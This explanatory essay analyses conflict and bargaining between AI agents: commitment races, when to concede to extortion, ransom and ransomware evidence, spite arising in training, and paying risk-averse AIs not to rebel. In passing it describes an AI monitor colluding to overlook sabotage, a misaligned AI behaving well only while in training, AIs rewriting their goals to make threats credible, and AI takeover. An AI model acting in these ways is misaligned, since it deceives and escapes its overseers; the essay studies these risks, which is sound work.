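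Kokotajlo answers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare in human society by arguing that an AI could commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligence could avoid outside influence by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster.

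*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) divides AI bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can make commitments, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. In the second, once each knows which final procedure the other has committed to, they bargain. These procedures can be conditional. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50. The agents still fight if one locks in a demand for 50 and the other for 70.

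An agent in this model can commit to a general principle, such as treating both sides impartially, and work out the details later, instead of locking in a number now or just waiting. But DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will predict each other correctly, so their commitments can still collide. The model also leaves out private information, reputation, and the developers' choice of whether to train a cooperative disposition. It therefore can't show how much such a disposition would help, but it does suggest applying the disposition to the decisions an agent makes before bargaining begins.

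A reluctance to make rigid commitments in ignorance would help most at that stage. An agent can have this trait and still refuse bad offers. Clifton also suggests fallback commitments, under which agents whose first demands clash try to resolve them by another procedure. A safe Pareto improvement could provide such a fallback. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caution also has risks. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that interventions meant to keep these improvements available could delay commitments that would support them.

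Making agents better at commitment doesn't fully solve the problem either. Clifton notes that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict. Making both agents more capable could therefore make their dispute more dangerous.

Some conflicts remain because of what the agents want. One cause is spite, and another is what Clifton calls unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Two unforgiving agents behave like the pair that locked in 60, except that neither chose its commitment. Proof and bargaining skill won't help if an agent prefers fighting to every available deal. Changing the agent's disposition has its most direct effect here because it removes the cause of the conflict.

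### What alignment would leave to do

Alignment would already prevent many of these conflicts. If Ash's owners don't want a ruinous court case, an aligned agent will try to avoid one, and it can ask them before doing anything irreversible. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that aligned agents will enter conflicts against their principals' considered wishes only if they lack some skill at cooperating or misunderstand what their principals want, and consultation also fails to correct the mistake.

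Consultation could fail because the agents have already locked in a design that prevents them from making credible promises, or because a catastrophe has left the overseers unable to intervene. AIs might also unintentionally distort their overseers' preferences. For example, a minister who has spent months with an AI adviser might approve a threat she would once have rejected. Torges (2021) likewise argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that successful alignment doesn't sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure.

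One objection is that this work can wait, because aligned AI assistants will soon be able to do the research much faster than people can. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni largely accept this and recommend putting off questions that can safely wait. But they favour working out now how overseers should use aligned assistants in bargaining, including which kinds of reasoning about commitments to discourage. An assistant can't undo a binding commitment that an earlier system has already made.

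If alignment fails, developers may have only a short time to make the AI less prone to conflict. A misaligned AI might at some point start behaving well only because it knows it is in training, and rewarding peaceful behaviour would then have little effect on its real goals. Developers would have to influence those goals earlier, and could probably do so only crudely. They might manage to avoid rewarding aggression, but they couldn't expect to teach the AI a subtle theory of when to concede.

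The case for a disposition is therefore narrower than the total risk of conflict suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophic conflict is 5 per cent, and that alignment and better bargaining skills would remove 3 percentage points of it. If half of the remaining risk has causes that a disposition can address, and the disposition prevents half of those conflicts, then Δp is 0.5 percentage points. If conflict would leave nothing of value, the disposition is worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the future by at most 0.5 per cent.

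Alignment work also lowers the risk of catastrophes that a reluctance to fight other AIs may do nothing to prevent, such as a single AI seizing control from people. For most developers, alignment should probably come first. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept that it could also be the better way to reduce conflict, and claim only that conflict-specific work deserves some of the effort. Some work is both, since finding and removing an unintended preference for fighting is itself alignment research. The argument for putting more effort into conflict-specific work is strongest for people who give great weight to s-risks, because they have the most reason to care what happens if alignment fails.

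### When AIs get along too well

Making AI systems better at cooperating could also help them collude against people's interests. Suppose a company uses one AI to check another's work for sabotage. If the two can make binding promises in private, the checker might agree to overlook the sabotage in return for a share of the gains. The tools that let Ash and Birch trust each other's promises would also let these two AIs trust each other's. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni acknowledge this danger and say it belongs in any overall assessment, but they don't analyse it.

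Some ways of protecting people could make conflict between AIs more likely. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of architectures, so that they find it harder to act together against humanity. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty as long as the mob can't coordinate. But AIs that think very differently may also find it harder to predict one another or agree on a settlement.

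A conflict-averse disposition carries less of this danger than better tools for making promises, because it doesn't give agents a new way to organise in secret. It could still do harm if it is too general. An AI that avoids every confrontation might fail to report another AI's misconduct or refuse to help shut that AI down. A developer would need to train the agent to settle disputes over resources peacefully but still expose any AI that deceives its overseers, even if that AI threatens to retaliate.

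## Working out how much extortion an accommodating agent invites

An agent known for conceding to threats will probably receive more of them, as critics of conflict-averse AI say. This objection is decisive only if the extra threats do the agent more harm than it avoids by conceding. A simple example shows how many extra threats that would take.

Suppose an extorter demands 20 units from a target. If the target refuses, the extorter carries out the threat, which costs it 5 and harms the target by 60. Let g be the target's give-in rate. The extorter gains 20 when the target gives in and loses 5 when it doesn't, so on average each threat earns it

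20g − 5(1 − g)

This is positive only if the target gives in more than one time in five.

A target that gives in to 90 per cent of threats loses an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 per threat. One that never gives in loses 60 per threat, but it should face fewer threats. If it faces fewer than 40 per cent as many, refusal is the better policy. An accommodating agent that receives ten threats loses 240, while a refuser loses 300 if it receives five and 180 if it receives three.

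The target can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. If it gives in 19 per cent of the time, the extorter loses slightly on average, and the target loses an average of 52.4 per threat instead of the 60 it would lose by always refusing. It has to refuse larger demands more often, because the extorter breaks even on a demand of d when the target gives in at a rate of 5/(5 + d). That rate is 50 per cent for a demand of 5, but only 10 per cent for a demand of 45.

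However, the target has to guess the extorter's costs. If carrying out the threat costs 1 instead of 5, the break-even rate for a demand of 20 falls below 5 per cent, and an agent that gives in 19 per cent of the time is well worth threatening. AI will probably make many threats cheaper to carry out, so a give-in rate that is safe today might later invite extortion.

### When the harm is irreversible

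Let H be the harm from an executed threat. With a demand of 20, the accommodating agent loses 18 + 0.1H per threat and the refuser loses H. Refusal is therefore better only if it cuts the number of threats to below this fraction of what it would otherwise be:

0.1 + 18/H

| Harm (H) | Loss per threat at a 90% give-in rate | Loss per threat with no giving in | Refusal must cut threats to below |
|---|---|---|---|
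| 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 60 | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 200 | 38 | 200 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 118 | 1,000 | 12% |

Irreversible damage usually means a large H, which makes a policy of refusal harder to justify. But it doesn't discourage the extorter, who still profits as long as the target gives in more than one time in five. If the target responds to the higher stakes by giving in more often, threatening it becomes more profitable.

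The bar never gets stricter than 10 per cent because the accommodating agent still refuses a tenth of the time. If it attracts more than ten times as many threats as a refuser, more threats will be carried out against it, on top of what it loses through its concessions. The disposition would then increase the risk of catastrophe, and the Δp in the earlier test would be negative. An agent that always gave in would avoid this increase as long as it had something left to concede.

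The table also assumes that the extorter demands 20 however much harm it can do, which seems unlikely. If it always demands half of H, refusal only has to cut threats to below 55 per cent, however large H is. But the target can't hand over more than it has, so refusal has to cut threats further when the threatened outcome is worse than losing everything. Suppose the extorter demands a whole future worth 100 and threatens to replace it with one worth −300. H is then 400, and refusal has to cut threats to below 0.1 + 90/400, or about 33 per cent.

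Conceding may also fail to prevent the harm. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a coercive threat must come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it complies. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, blames missing assurances for many of the failures of strong states, whose coercion succeeds only about a third of the time. He studies attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He argues that the more credible a threat is, the less credible the promise not to punish a target that complies.

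If there is a 10 per cent chance that the extorter does the harm anyway, conceding means an expected loss of 20 + 6 = 26 when H is 60, and 20 + 100 = 120 when H is 1,000. An extorter who has stolen secret files can keep a copy and demand another 20 later. When H is 60, the target has lost more by the fourth payment than it would have by refusing. Advanced AI systems might be able to prove that they will stop after one payment, which would make conceding safer but extortion more profitable.

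### Extorters who threaten anyway

Refusal deters an extorter only if the extorter can tell that the target will refuse. Suppose half of all targets give in 90 per cent of the time, the other half never do, and nobody can tell them apart. The average give-in rate is 45 per cent, so threatening everyone is worthwhile. The refusers then get no benefit from their policy and suffer because others give in.

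AI agents may be easier to predict than people. A rival could buy access to the model that Ash's agent runs on and threaten it in thousands of simulated disputes. Such testing would help a model that reliably refuses, since extorters could learn that it refuses without harming anyone. But if one firm's agent gives in, extorters also learn something about every other firm that uses the same model.

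An extorter may also commit itself before learning anything about the target. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that RAND later reprinted, models coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can then accept this or punish. Threats tend to be implausible because punishing the victim harms the threatener too. Ellsberg lists four ways to make them more plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational.

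A threat needn't be very plausible to work. A victim that considers only the present dispute should pay 20 to avoid a harm of 60 if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in three. If the harm is 1,000, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. An agent that fears irreversible harm and judges each threat separately will therefore pay people who are almost certainly bluffing. To avoid this, it needs to choose a policy before any threat arrives and then stick to it.

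Finally, refusal may fail because the extorter doesn't mind what it loses by punishing. It might be spiteful, or it might want to frighten other targets. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter that has twenty targets and may want one of them to resist. With the figures from the example above, punishing that one costs the extorter 5, and if this frightens the other nineteen into paying, the extorter collects 380. Only a large number of refusers could deter such an extorter.

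The target may have an audience too. It loses 40 more by refusing this time than by giving in, but an accommodating agent would lose 24 to each future threat, so refusing is better if it prevents at least two. A reputation for refusing is much less useful if the agent expects no more disputes of this size, and there may well be none after a dispute that could end civilisation.

### Telling extortion from hard bargaining

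An agent that refuses extortion but compromises in ordinary disputes must be able to tell the two apart. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, compares each outcome with a default, which is what would happen if nobody made a threat. In extortion, the extorter does best if the victim surrenders, but the victim prefers the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. In ordinary bargaining, neither side threatens anything worse than walking away.

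People often disagree about what the default is. Suppose Ash's main product uses a patent that Birch owns, and Birch says it will end the licence unless Ash pays an extra 20. Without the licence, Ash would lose 60 and Birch would lose 5 in fees, the same numbers as before. If the default is that the licence continues, Birch is extorting Ash. If the licence was about to expire anyway, Birch is offering something worth 60 for 20, and Ash would be foolish to refuse on principle.

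*Extortion and trade negotiations* gives several real examples of disputes over the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Negotiators also try to change the default, for instance by saying that they would like to help but can't control their army.

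Payoffs alone won't settle such disagreements because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two sides are in effect negotiating what the target will give in return for the threat not being carried out. The difference between extortion and trade lies largely in norms about what people may do to each other. A developer would have to teach an agent those norms, and agents that learned different norms could clash, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did over fairness.

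A fair warning is also different from extortion. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a threat as someone's claim that they will do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes. By that standard, Birch's earlier threat to sue was only a warning, because Birch would prefer to sue if the offer didn't improve. An agent that treats it as extortion and refuses to improve its offer will end up in court needlessly.

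Extorters can exploit this by presenting their threats as warnings. An AI system might even make the warning true, by changing its own goals so that it wants to do the harm or by building a successor that does. This is a version of Ellsberg's fourth technique that humans can't easily use. To guard against it, an agent would have to find out how its rival came to have those goals, which may be very hard, and refuse to give in if the rival adopted them to gain leverage.

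### Fearful rivals and greedy ones

Many demands come from rivals who are afraid, and a policy designed for extorters can make these rivals more dangerous. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two models of how states get into wars. In the deterrence model, an aggressor tests its opponent, takes any concession as a sign of weakness and then demands more. The standard example is Hitler after the Munich agreement. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's defensive measures as preparations for attack. People often describe the lead-up to the First World War this way.

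Giving way therefore calms a fearful rival and encourages a greedy one. Suppose that standing firm leads to war 20 per cent of the time with either kind of rival. Conceding lowers this to 5 per cent with a fearful rival but raises it to 30 per cent with a greedy one. If the agent loses nothing by the concession itself, conceding is worthwhile when the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to be fearful.

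If an agent gives up 20 by conceding and a war would do 1,000 of damage, conceding is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 48 per cent likely to be fearful. For even more destructive wars, this threshold falls back towards 40 per cent but never below it. An agent that is fairly sure its rival is greedy should therefore not concede, however terrible a war would be, because conceding to a greedy rival makes war more likely.

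The two kinds of rival can be hard to tell apart, since both build weapons and say they feel threatened. The agent can test a rival by making a small, reversible concession and seeing whether further demands follow. But a greedy rival that expects such a test can behave well until the stakes are higher.

It may be better to offer a rival reassurance than resources, because a disposition to reassure is less exploitable. If Birch's AI fears an attack, Ash's agent could let it inspect a weapons site or agree to keep its own forces away from a border. This removes much of a fearful rival's reason to fight and gives a greedy one less to use later than resources would, although an inspection can also reveal weaknesses.

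### Ransoms for hostages

Governments have followed different policies on ransoms for decades, so kidnapping gives some evidence of how extorters respond to a reputation for paying. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say publicly that they don't pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries, most of them also in the EU, whose governments reportedly do pay.

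The researchers used a statistical model of how often kidnappings occur and when the rate changes. They estimated that concessions to kidnappers led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), an earlier study, also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings, ahead of violent endings and deaths.

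These effects are large, but not large enough to justify refusal in the example with a harm of 60. If concessions raise kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent, refusing cuts them to between 53 and 61 per cent of their former number, and refusal had to cut threats to below 40. However, no country in the study went from giving in 90 per cent of the time to never giving in, and a change that large might have a bigger effect. Jenkins's 2018 review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports that between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in about 24 per cent of cases involving the ten paying countries, compared with 11 per cent for Americans and 10 per cent for Britons.

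Jenkins himself doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. One database records 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. He sees no clear fall in kidnappings after the United States adopted its policy in 1973, and there were more kidnappings in the 1990s than in the 1970s. Americans were kidnapped more often than any other nationality he compares, followed by Britons. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which covered 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

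Those counts are weaker evidence than they look, because there may be more Americans in dangerous places and because a count of kidnappings can't include the ones that refusal prevented. Brandt and his colleagues tried to estimate how many refusal prevented, but other things changed at the same time, which weakens their method. For example, Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

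Both sides could be partly right. If kidnappers mostly take whichever foreigner they can find, ransoms will encourage kidnapping in general without putting the paying country's citizens at much greater risk than anyone else's. A country that refuses then suffers all the harm from refusing but shares the benefit with other countries. This would also explain why Jenkins finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it.

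His account of why refusal might not deter kidnappers closely matches the assumptions above. They may not know about the policy. They may not believe it, and the Reagan administration gave them good reason to doubt it when it secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Or they may not care, because they want publicity, a human shield or money from the victim's employer.

The case for refusing looks stronger in Brazil. In September 1969 the government released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. The following year guerrillas won the release of 40 for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss one. But in Uruguay the government refused to negotiate and kidnappings continued. In Argentina the government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

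Refusing to pay can also make each kidnapping deadlier. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study which found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, 32 per cent of their British ones and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. Suppose a country that pays suffers 100 kidnappings and 12 deaths. If refusing cuts the kidnappings to between 53 and 61, deaths will rise unless the killing rate stays below about 20 per cent. At the British rate, between 17 and 20 hostages would die.

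This calculation is crude. Jihadists killed Americans partly because they hated the United States, and the calculation leaves out people killed in attacks that ransoms funded. Still, it shows that a policy can reduce threats without reducing the harm they do.

Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs matters more than any policy on concessions. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic cases, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon in the United States because the kidnappers usually go to prison. Similarly, in the original example, threatening a target that gives in 90 per cent of the time earns the extorter 17.5 on average, so an expected penalty above 17.5 makes the threat unprofitable. Accommodating agents would thus be much safer in a world that reliably punished extortion. Developers might also limit the harm from threats in other ways, such as giving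 agents surrogate goals.

### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. In December 2026 the British government announced a plan to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* says the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, though medium and large ones would have to report the payments.

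No published study appears to have measured the effect of a ransomware payment ban. North Carolina and Florida already stop public bodies from paying, but one expert told StateScoop it was too soon to know whether those laws work, and another doubted they would have much effect. Payments have already fallen, which will make the British ban hard to evaluate. Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) shows that payments reported to American authorities fell in 2024 from a peak of $1.1 billion in 2023.

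Lower payment rates have not visibly deterred ransomware gangs so far. Bashir (2026), in *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*, reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Total payments fell by about 8 per cent in 2025, to $820 million, while the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50 per cent. Revenue per claimed attack therefore fell by almost 40 per cent. Some of the rise in claimed attacks may reflect more refusals rather than more attacks, because gangs often publicise the victims who refuse to pay.

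Fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, according to the same Chainalysis research. That may still be enough to sustain the gangs, since publishing stolen files costs very little. The median payment also rose by 368 per cent, and with larger payments, a smaller share of victims has to pay for attacks to break even.

A ban on ransom payments in one country also lowers the average payment rate very little. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop of 38 people, mostly from industry, held by the British defence think tank RUSI. Some participants doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much, because most gangs are opportunistic and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. If 5 per cent of victims stopped paying and the rest still paid 30 per cent of the time, the average would fall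 only to 28.5 per cent. Gangs that choose their targets might move to private companies, as the Argentine guerrillas did.

A ban works as a commitment because it makes giving in more expensive. In the example with a harm of 60, a fine of more than 40 makes paying the 20 worse than refusing. But if a hospital expects patients to die and puts the harm at 1,000, the fine would have to exceed 980, and the government would be under great pressure to make an exception. A developer that forbids its AI to concede would face the same pressure once the threatened harm was irreversible, and the ban would do little to deter an extorter that expected the developer to override the AI.

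## Making agents less spiteful or more averse to risk

A developer can overrule an agent during a crisis, but changing the agent's preferences is harder because agents generally try to preserve them. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that this makes preferences a good place to intervene. An AI that never acquires a desire to hurt others may remain without one even if the rest of its alignment fails.

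Developers could try to keep agents from becoming spiteful, because spite makes conflict more attractive to them. They could also try to instil risk aversion, which usually makes conflict less attractive. Both changes tend to make peace easier to reach, but they can leave the agent with a smaller share of what is in dispute.

### What spite does to a dispute

Macé and colleagues describe several forms of spite. An agent might wish harm on everyone, on those it thinks have wronged it, or on members of a particular group. Few people want to hurt others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is very common, and hostility to outsiders seems to have played a large part in historical genocides. An agent that punishes cheating only to deter more of it isn't spiteful, though it may behave the same way as one that is.

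In the 100-unit dispute, a fight leaves each side with 30 on average. Suppose Ash's agent subtracts s times Birch's gain from its own. A fight is then worth 30 − 30s to it, and a settlement that gives it x is worth x − s(100 − x). It will settle only if x is at least

(30 + 70s) / (1 + s)

| Weight on the rival's gain (s) | Least the agent will accept | Splits that two such agents can agree on |
|---|---|---|
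| 0 | 30 | 30–70 |
| 0.1 | 33.6 | 33.6–66.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3–56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50–50 only |

With a weight of 1, each agent cares only about the gap between them. On average, a fight takes the same amount from both and leaves that gap unchanged, so neither minds fighting. With any higher weight, they can't reach any agreement.

Even mild spite makes other causes of conflict more dangerous. With a spite weight of 0.5, two overconfident agents will fight over this resource if each puts its chance of winning at just over 61 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent if neither is spiteful.

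Spite can also make carrying out a threat worthwhile for an extorter. In the earlier example, an extorter lost 5 by carrying out a threat that harmed its target by 60. If the extorter values its target's loss at a tenth of its own gain, it gets 6 from the harm, for a net gain of 1, so no policy of refusal will deter it. Some spiteful agents might cause suffering even without a dispute, which is one reason people who worry about s-risks pay attention to spite.

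### How training could produce spite

The most direct way to train spite into agents is to reward them for beating others. Suppose a developer trains agents in groups and keeps only the highest scorer in each group. An agent can score 10 while its rival scores 12, or score 6 while holding the rival to 3. The first option would be better if the developer judged agents by their own scores, but the second is better when only the top agent survives. An agent that values its rivals' losses will easily find the second option.

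Spite can also benefit an agent because others know about it. In the game of Chicken, other drivers will swerve to avoid a driver who is known to enjoy crashes. Training agents in games like this could therefore select for spite as a kind of commitment. But the trait has to be visible. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection doesn't favour wanting others to do well or badly when nobody can observe the preference.

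AI systems might also learn spite from people. If a model is trained to imitate human negotiators, its training data will include some who retaliate when they gain nothing by it. People playing economic games take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and when they set a punishment, they focus more on matching the offence than on preventing another. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, so a model that imitates them could learn to treat every dispute as zero-sum.

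Finally, an AI might generalise badly from training that looked harmless. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, none carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. After deployment, one accidental breach could trigger permanent punishment.

These routes are mostly theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on games with a fixed total to divide makes models generally spiteful, but it had not published the results as of its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. It has also helped show that models can develop broadly malicious characters after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on narrow kinds of bad behaviour. In one case study, this happened even though the examples contained no bad behaviour. Bad generalisation therefore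 looks like a real possibility, although malice towards users differs from wanting to ruin a bargaining opponent. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the group now puts more emphasis on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge, and less on measuring them.

### Removing it, and what that costs

Most of the remedies Macé and colleagues propose block one of these routes. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of their rank. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that build the same skills, and leave out games that resemble Chicken. They could tell human demonstrators how to behave in disputes, or filter spiteful examples out of the data. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. Some contests may have to stay, because debate, a proposed safety method, has AI systems argue against each other.

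Another proposal is to reward agents for benefiting others, which would offset whatever part of the reward encourages spite. But this could make agents too accommodating. If Ash's agent came to value Birch's gain a fifth as much as its own, it would accept 20 instead of holding out for 30. Developers also want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they need tests that distinguish spite from sensible deterrence.

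Removing an agent's spite can worsen the terms it gets. Suppose Ash's agent has a spite weight of 0.5, Birch's agent has no spite, and both know this. The range of possible shares for Ash is then 43.3 to 70, and if they settle at the midpoint, Ash gets 56.7 instead of 50. Even if the narrower range leads to a fight one time in ten, Ash averages 54, Birch averages 42, and the other 4 units are lost. Ash's owners therefore have a selfish reason to keep the spite, although it makes the two firms poorer in total. If Birch's agent becomes equally spiteful, the midpoint returns to 50, and both firms face a higher risk of conflict without getting better terms.

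Macé and colleagues reply that rivals may barely react when an agent becomes less spiteful. A rival may not know what shaped the agent's preferences, or may already have made commitments that don't depend on them. Ash would then get the same offers as before and be more willing to accept them. The reply also implies that spite nobody knows about is useless as well as dangerous. Birch might offer 40 if it thinks Ash's agent is an ordinary negotiator. The spiteful agent wants 43.3, so they go to court, and Ash gets 30 on average.

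The reply is less convincing if AI systems become able to inspect one another, as some of the more optimistic forecasts of AI bargaining assume. It is weakest for spite that developed as a commitment, because such spite works only if rivals can see it, and they could probably also see that it was gone.

Another part of the reply is that these measures matter most if alignment fails. The AI getting worse deals would then be pursuing goals its developers never wanted, so they would have little reason to mind. Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. That seems fair, and the case is stronger for the easiest measures, such as no longer selecting agents by rank, because this doesn't teach agents to concede anything.

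### Whether developers can shape an AI that ends up misaligned

If reducing spite matters most when alignment fails, developers have to influence the goals of a system they have failed to align. Macé and colleagues consider two ways training might do this.

An AI's goals might depend heavily on the order in which it learns things. In that case, it would first pick up rough motivations that earn reward, and these would later develop into a lasting goal. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict both which early motivations a training environment produces and how those motivations turn into the lasting goal. An early habit of harming rivals might disappear before the lasting goal forms, in which case removing it would achieve nothing.

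Alternatively, the order might hardly matter. The AI's goals would depend on what the training rewards and on which goals neural networks learn most easily. A less competitive reward would then help if the AI came to care about something close to what its developers rewarded, but not if neural networks naturally tend to produce an AI that hides its goals and pretends to behave well.

Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can make a misaligned AI less spiteful, but they don't think current knowledge rules it out. They argue for trying partly because some of the measures would require little sacrifice and developers could easily be persuaded to adopt them. By the test used earlier, a measure that requires almost no sacrifice is worth taking even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe only slightly. One that requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up competitive training that makes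 a product better, would need much better evidence than anyone has.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Risk aversion may be part of the reason that people rarely try to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose giving AI systems the same attitude, so that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. They recommend aiming for a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

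where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including its expected future pay. Utility is 0 for an AI with nothing and about 0.63 with $100. It gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it, so even the whole universe is worth slightly less than 1.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. The expected utility of rebelling is then at most 0.5, however large the prize. People offer the AI $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. The utility of $394 is about 0.9806, and 51 per cent of that is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. An AI with the same beliefs that valued every dollar equally would want about 98 per cent of the universe in return for cooperating.

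If q is the chance of payment and p the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed

100 × ln(q / (q − p))

An offer of $180 is enough to outweigh an even chance of taking over if the chance of payment is 60 per cent, and $82 is enough if it is 90 per cent. No offer works if the AI thinks payment is no more likely than a successful takeover, so the proposal fails for an AI that is almost certain to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker systems will come first, and that people could pay those systems to reveal their misalignment or help with safety research.

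The sums are small enough to allow for large errors in estimating an AI's risk aversion. An offer worth $394 today comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10 per cent a year. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be less than its work is worth. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. An extremely cautious AI might choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 for cooperating.

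Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already owns. So the AI won't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

### What carries over to disputes between AI systems

The proposal is about rebellion against humans, where people set the terms and want the AI to be cheap to satisfy. In a dispute between two AI systems, each system's rival also wants it to be cheap to satisfy. An agent with the utility function above would take $70 over an even chance of any prize, however large, so Birch could buy its claim to half a galaxy for $70.

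The square-root agent from the 100-unit dispute, which would settle for 15, is less extreme. The table shows what happens to Ash when its agent has different preferences and Birch's agent is neither spiteful nor risk-averse. The last column uses the Nash bargaining solution.

| Ash's agent | Least it will accept | Width of the bargaining range | Ash's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, weight 1 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
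| Spiteful, weight 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| Neither spiteful nor risk-averse | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Risk-averse (square root) | 15 | 55 | 39.6 |

Anything that makes peace easier in this table also lowers Ash's share. Even if the risk-averse agent settles every dispute, Ash's owners lose by having it unless an ordinary agent would have fought more than about 52 per cent of the time. But the two firms together gain as soon as it prevents a single fight.

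Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved a general result of this kind in *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. If one of two bargainers becomes more risk-averse, the other ends up at least as well off as before under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The theorem concerns bargaining over sure outcomes, and risk aversion in that setting explains only a little of Ash's loss here. If a failure to agree gave each side a certain 30, Ash's share would fall only from 50 to about 49. The rest of the fall, to 39.6, happens because a fight is a gamble and only Ash's agent is averse to gambles.

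Roth and Rothblum (1982) found an exception. When an agreement might leave a bargainer worse off than no agreement would, risk aversion can improve that bargainer's terms, because the other side has to offer more to make the risk acceptable. Treaties between AI systems could often carry this risk, since an agent that disarms under a treaty that later collapses may be worse off than if it had never signed. The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's attitude to risk. A rival that doesn't know an agent is risk-averse has no reason to lower its offer. Similarly, a rival has no reason to raise its offer to a spiteful agent if it can't see the spite.

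Threats are a more serious problem. With the utility function above, an agent that has nothing would gain less than 1 unit of utility from getting the whole universe, but would lose about 147 units from losing $500. Such an agent would pay up to $90 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing $500, although that risk costs it only $5 on average. An extorter could therefore profit from threatening it even if 99 out of 100 threats were bluffs. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

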